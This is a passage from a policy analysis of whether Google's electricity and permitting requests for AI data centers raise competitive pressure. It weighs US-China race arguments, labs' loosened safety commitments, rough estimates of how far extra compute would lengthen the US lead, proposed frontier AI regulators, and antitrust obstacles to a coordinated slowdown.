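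In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. The government has concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, and there is no sign of a national crash program. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" toward it. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

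This is good evidence about China's public policy but weaker evidence about any secret plans, and it doesn't establish why China is holding back. If the reason is a shortage of advanced chips, China might start racing once its factories can make enough of them. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already say they want to build AGI.

Even some critics of the race story accept that the rivalry is real. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition and its risks genuine but the usual account incomplete. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think some rivalry is inevitable for now. They disagree with supporters of racing mainly about whether China is pursuing the same goal, and whether there is a finish line that gives the winner lasting dominance.

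In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing. He expected the Chinese government to recognize the importance of AGI whatever Americans said. He argued that with a comfortable lead, the United States could use part of it to spend extra time on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. His point about safety agrees with the 2013 model, in which a larger lead lets the winner be more careful.

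But the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI, while showing little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States built such a system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more generally that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rival has a strong reason to prevent that, perhaps by force. Assuming such an advantage makes the race seem worth winning, but it also makes the race more likely to end in war.

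The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could make the world more stable. A long period in which nobody knows who is ahead could be dangerous, since each side might fear the worst. But racing through that period would leave less time to learn how to control the systems, so her argument is stronger on the risk of war than on AI safety.

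### Have developers become less careful?

Several events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that competition has affected safety practice. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1's release can't have caused the decision, since Trump had promised it during his campaign, but Sacks did use competition to justify removing a safety requirement.

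In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, since automated tests can quickly check for known dangers while people need time to discover new ones.

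OpenAI also revised its safety policy that month to say it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to check first that the risks have changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its standards, but the policy still allows it to lower them in response to a less careful competitor.

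Anthropic is the clearest case. In 2023 it promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to accept such limits alone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Slowing down only when it is ahead is much like what the leader does in the 2013 model.

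Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weaker example. The company released the model in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card, which describes the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Google was competing hard at the time, but the delay doesn't prove that it skipped any tests or that competition made the card late.

Kaplan's explanation is valuable because he gave it publicly and it did not flatter his company. But executives have a reason to blame competitors, since that makes their own decisions look unavoidable. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without rivals. The evidence is enough to show that competition influenced some safety commitments, but not how much more dangerous any model became as a result.

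Developers have also added safeguards while competing. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI added similar protections against biological misuse to its ChatGPT agent. These protections mostly block dangerous requests to a finished model, so they delay a company less than a pause in training would.

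## Do Google's requests raise or lower competitive pressure?

More electricity would help American AI developers compete with Chinese ones, but it would do little to give one American developer an advantage over another. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, calls the situation a "double race". In a Stanford University interview that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said the contest between companies is "pretty life or death for them", with the rivalry between the United States and China on top of it. He also said the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer who takes longer to make a system safe gives an advantage to one who doesn't.

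Google's requests for power lines and permits could therefore affect one race without changing the other. Talk of a race with China is a separate matter, because Google could make all its energy requests without mentioning China, and its written requests mostly don't mention it.

### Would more power widen the American lead?

Supporters of the buildout can argue that it makes AI safer because a bigger grid lets American developers run more chips, more chips keep them further ahead of China, and a comfortable lead gives them time to be careful. Each step is plausible, but the effect gets smaller from one step to the next.

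As a test, assume that by 2030 Google's requests let the United States run 10% more AI computing power than it otherwise could. That is generous for power lines and reactors, most of which would open later, though perhaps not for flexible connections and better use of existing lines. The United States had about five times China's AI computing power in 2025, and its models are about nine months ahead on private tests. If the lead grows by the same amount each time that ratio doubles, the extra computing power adds:

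9 months × ln(1.1) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.5 months

The country would gain about two weeks. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation assumes the whole lead comes from computing power, and much of it may come from better methods. A 50% increase in computing power would add a little over two months, but Google's proposals seem unlikely to produce one that large by 2030.

Talk of a race with China could easily cancel a gain of this size. Two weeks is about 6% of nine months, and in the 2013 racing model a 6% rise in hostility would cancel the benefit of a 6% longer lead. Nobody can measure hostility that precisely, but a company that wants the buildout to make AI safer has a good reason not to mention China when arguing for it.

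Phillips-Robins and colleagues give another reason to want democracies ahead. They argue that catastrophic accidents are more likely if authoritarian governments lead the race, because those governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. The Soviet Union, for example, initially stayed silent about the Chernobyl nuclear accident. This argument supports having a lead, which the United States already has, but it gives little reason to value extending that lead by two weeks.

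Building in the United States also puts data centers under American law, which helps most with security. American authorities can investigate spying at a site in Ohio, but they need the host government's cooperation at a site in the Persian Gulf. Location matters less for safety testing, because the federal government's power over AI companies doesn't depend much on where their computers are. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Officials could presumably have done the same if Anthropic's data centers had been abroad.

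### Could any one company use the lead?

A nine-month lead over China doesn't give Google room to slow down if another American company is only weeks behind. Anthropic's safety policy follows the same logic, since the company would consider delaying development only if it was leading the race itself.

Most of Google's requests can't widen that kind of lead, because its American competitors would use the same grid. If Google had 3 GW for AI and a rival had 2 GW, a reform that let both grow by a quarter would still leave Google with 1.5 times as much as its rival. A reform that gave each of them another gigawatt would cut that to 1.33 times. Private contracts can widen the lead, because OpenAI can't buy the electricity that Google has agreed to buy from Constellation's reactors.

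A power shortage may even favor Google. It designs its own chips, has been buying power on a large scale since 2010 and can afford expensive shortcuts, so a smaller developer probably suffers more. Relieving the shortage could let more companies reach the frontier, and in most versions of the 2013 model, more competitors make the race more dangerous. This is speculative, because a lack of chips and researchers also keeps companies out. If a shortage does favor Google, that is a reason to doubt that its public requests are mainly meant to beat its American rivals, since a company with that aim might prefer to let the shortage continue and pay for ways around it.

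American developers could use a national lead for safety only if they slowed down together or the government made them. Neither will happen automatically. Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that researchers can solve the technical risks "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that this is not happening at present. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). If officials treat every proposal to use the lead for safety as a threat to the lead, a longer lead will not make anyone more careful.

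### Is a power shortage a useful brake?

If extra time makes AI safer, an electricity shortage might seem helpful, because it slows every American developer without anyone having to negotiate an agreement. Google's requests would then add to the danger by removing that constraint.

But for now, a power shortage would probably hurt the customers of ordinary AI services before it delayed the frontier. A company without enough power will protect its most valuable work, and training a frontier model has recently taken less power than many people expected. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) predicted that a single training run would use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. At the chip speeds used earlier, a 2 GW site performs 10²⁶ operations in about 28 hours, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. The prediction could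 still come true.

Having less computing power would slow research experiments somewhat, but safety researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a company facing a shortage might cut their share first.

A shortage also ends at a time unrelated to safety. If better methods double what each chip can do during a year of waiting, and a lab's power supply then doubles, its effective computing power quadruples in one step. Researchers get an extra year to study the older models, which is somewhat useful, but no chance to study anything in between. Developers may also build abroad, since another year's delay would knock the United States out of first place in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking.

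A shortage of electricity probably slows American AI a little, and granting Google's requests would speed it up a little. For someone who wants a slower pace, a rule on AI training would be much more effective than a shortage of electrical transformers.

### Does a new data center make waiting more expensive?

The money spent on data centers may affect competitive pressure more than the electricity does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's economic output. The owner of a new data center may have loans to repay, chips that lose value every month and investors who expect revenue. These can affect a rational company's decisions, even though money it has already spent should not.

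The Carnegie figures give a rough idea of the pressure. Opening a 100-megawatt site a year late costs more than $500 million, or about $5 billion for a gigawatt. Holding back one model costs less than leaving the building empty, because the chips can run older models in the meantime. If the new model would make the site a quarter more valuable, a 30-day safety review costs:

$5 billion × (30 ÷ 365) × ¼ ≈ $100 million per gigawatt

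A company with 5 GW would lose about $500 million from a month of testing. Google can afford that, but an executive who wants a second month would have to justify losing another $500 million. The contracts that protect households add to the pressure because they make a company pay for most of its reserved power even if it doesn't use it, so it saves less by slowing down. This effect is small because chips cost far more than power.

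AI companies seem to know that investors can pressure them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

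Google's requests raise competitive pressure indirectly. They let companies build data centers faster, and each additional data center gives its owner another reason to release products on time.

### The effects compared

The table separates the energy requests from the race argument and includes a frontier regulator for comparison. Its entries are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Request or argument | US lead over China | Lead among US firms | Hostility | Time for safety work |
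|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long power lines between regions | Almost no change before 2034 | No change | No change | Almost no change before 2034 |
| Faster environmental reviews | Slightly longer | No change | No change | Slightly less |
| Flexible connections and better use of existing lines | Longer, perhaps by weeks | Slightly favors firms that can move work between sites, including Google | No change | Slightly less |
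| Support for new reactors | Almost no change before 2032 | Slightly favors firms with contracts | No change | Almost no change before 2032 |
| Describing AI as a race with China | No direct effect | No direct effect | Higher | Less, if officials then resist safety rules |
| Frontier regulator with common standards | Slightly shorter, if tests delay releases | Less advantage from cutting corners | Lower, if firms trust the tests | More |

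The energy requests therefore seem close to neutral, and people worried about a race to the bottom should probably work on coordination between developers instead. Electricity helps careful and careless developers alike, and in Gan's model a common rule for every lab achieved far more than one lab's restraint. But the arguments made for the requests can still affect competitive pressure. Governments can also attach conditions to their help, and so far they have asked for very little on safety.

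### What Google offers on coordination

In June 2026 Google proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI that could "address coordination problems". That is the right target, but the regulator's early audits would do little about those problems, because they would check once a year whether each company had followed its own safety framework. A company that promised three months of testing and one that promised a week could both pass, so the pressure to promise less would remain until the regulator set common standards.

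The audit reports would also stay confidential. Google has a legitimate reason for this, since a report might describe security weaknesses. But a developer is more likely to be careful if it can see that its rivals are, and it can't learn that from a secret report. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's head of global affairs, describes the audits as "voluntary".

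In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects to Google's suggestion that the regulator's board should weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". He argues that if speed is a national priority, companies can portray caution as a threat to American competitiveness, and a release schedule can become part of the national interest. He would prefer a board with a public-interest majority, funding required by law, and public summaries of the audits. The race framing could do more harm in the design of a safety regulator than in a speech about power lines.

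Hassabis published a stronger version in July. He modeled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. At first, frontier labs would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board. He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger becomes serious enough, which Google's June paper does not propose.

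Mandatory testing would help with the prisoner's dilemma he described at Stanford. A lab loses less by spending 30 days on tests if its competitors must do the same. But it wouldn't stop a race to train models, because a company could keep working on its next model while the regulator examined the last one.

Hassabis hoped the body would start work before the end of 2026. In September OpenAI said it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now planning a body of their own. The lack of federal backing would be a serious weakness, because AI companies could decline to join. FINRA can discipline brokers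 because the law requires most of them to belong to it. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) had warned that such a regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices then being made.

The White House accord that Google signed on September 29 is weaker still. It is a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accepted four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu notes that the text leaves room for future laws, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump backed more data centers at the same time, so the government was encouraging faster construction while leaving safety mostly to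 the companies.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Many lab employees want more than audits. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The difficulty, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

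On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis responded favorably the same day. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His endorsement was notable because he is a senior Google executive, but it did not commit Google to anything.

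Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, arguing that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because customers end up with worse products or higher prices. The plaintiffs say subscribers are harmed in the same way if rivals agree to improve their AI more slowly than they would under competition. They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

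That phrase describes the problem the agreement was supposed to solve. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but the signatories were saying that no company can easily do that. The case could fail because public statements of support may not amount to an agreement. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of detailed discussions with rivals.

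In June, Felstead (2026) had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had raised. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them.

Google could lobby openly for a common limit on the pace of AI development, with much less legal risk than if it agreed on one privately with competitors. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that AI companies may ask Congress, the White House or any other agency for regulation. Google has not called for such a limit in its policy papers, though it has lobbied for years for a faster grid.

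Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance among the obstacles to a slowdown. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and supporters of racing will keep raising that objection until the two governments reach some agreement.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November.

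None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. An incident channel could still help, because each government could ask about an alarming event before assuming the worst. The talks also undermine the claim that American restraint is pointless because China will never cooperate, though they are far too recent to show that China will.

Google's international proposals do not adequately address China. Its June paper suggests that friendly governments could accept a model once the American regulator had verified it. That would save companies from repeating tests in several countries, but China is unlikely to accept American certification. Hassabis hopes an American body would be the starting point for shared international standards, but he does not explain how China would join.

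### What do Anthropic and OpenAI ask for?

In its energy lobbying, Anthropic has in several ways asked for more than Google has, even though Basu calls its CEO, Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. A company's energy lobbying therefore doesn't reliably show how worried it is about AI.

Anthropic wanted the federal government to lease military and Energy Department land to data center developers, which would free them from state and local zoning. It suggested that the Energy Department use its existing powers to approve power lines in place of state regulators. As a last resort, the government could order utilities to connect projects critical to national security. Like Google, Anthropic wanted new exclusions from environmental review, more transformer factories and more energy workers.

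Anthropic also made the race argument more openly. Google's 2025 energy paper never mentions China, while *Build AI in America* compares the US and Chinese permitting systems at length. It warns about "our adversaries' capacity to cut corners and build quickly", but adds that the United States should not copy China's methods. Anthropic also said that competition between AI developers "can unlock enormous opportunities for innovation", though its chief executive asked those developers to slow down fourteen months later.

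OpenAI has made similar but larger requests. In October 2025 it urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year and warned of an "electron gap" with China. It also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. But Altman also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Google's lobbying is weak evidence of whether it is worried. Suppose 90% of worried companies would ask for more power, and 95% of unworried ones would. An observer who initially thought a company was 50% likely to be worried should lower that to 49% if it asks. Declining to ask would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability to 67%.

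Companies worried about AI risk may still make such requests because they think that somebody will build powerful AI regardless, and that a careful developer can influence the outcome only if it is at the frontier, which takes chips and electricity. This reasoning could be correct for one company and still make the race worse when every company adopts it. It also suits the commercial interests of a business that wants to grow.

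The rules a company supports for itself are better evidence than its energy requests. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for binding regulation, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would require developers to put frontier models through technical testing. He also listed laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported. Google says it has backed state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside experts to test frontier models before public release, an agreement that their companies' energy requests would not have revealed.

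### Help in exchange for safety

The US government has already tried attaching safety conditions to infrastructure support. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed an order telling the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for large AI data centers. Developers who leased the sites would get faster permits and help with grid connections. In return, they would have to pay for construction, bring enough new clean power to match their needs, protect their facilities and models against theft, and evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed there.

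Nobody found out how well this would work, because Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025. His new order, which also told agencies to speed up permits for data centers, kept the offer of federal land but dropped the requirement to evaluate models. A later government can drop any condition that rests only on an executive order.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has suggested a narrower bargain, in which developers in "special compute zones" would get faster permits and other help in return for stronger security. The exchange could appeal to both sides. At the Carnegie Endowment's rate, opening a one-gigawatt data center six months earlier would earn its owner about $2.5 billion, so the owner should accept security measures costing several hundred million.

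Better security could also reduce the pressure to race. If a rival can steal a finished model, the leading developer can quickly lose its lead, so it has little to gain from using that lead to proceed more carefully. But a developer with good security can still rush its safety tests, so the bargain would also need testing requirements.

There are several objections to conditions of this kind:

- **Companies can avoid them.** A developer who builds on private land with its own gas turbines may need little from the federal government. Conditions will bind only where the help is worth more than they cost.
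- **They apply to places, while the danger comes from models.** A company could train a model at a site with strict rules and run it at a hundred others, or do the reverse. The rules would have to cover all of a company's frontier models, wherever it trained them.
- **They accumulate.** Biden's order also included conditions on clean power, labor and American-made chips. Each had its supporters, but a developer facing all of them might prefer to wait for an ordinary permit.
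- **They may favor the largest companies.** Google can hire a security team for each site more easily than a startup can. Limiting the rules to very large data centers would reduce this problem.

The first objection is most serious for environmental permits, because many data centers on private land don't need them. It is weaker for grid connections, because a company that wants a gigawatt from the grid has to apply for it. Utilities are quoting Google waits of five to ten years, so a faster connection would be valuable enough for regulators to attach real conditions to it. But it would be unfair for a data center to move ahead of a hospital or a factory because its owner had passed an AI audit. To avoid this, regulators could reserve the faster track for capacity that data centers supply or pay for themselves.

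The federal government has less to bargain with than it did a year ago, because the new permitting law gave developers much of what they wanted without setting any conditions on AI safety. But the law does charge data centers for grid upgrades, so Congress has accepted that they should give something in return for public help. The government also still controls federal land, loans and the new rules for connecting large customers to the grid. Google has already accepted conditions on electricity bills and local jobs in order to build, and it could also accept a requirement to pass the audits it proposed in June.
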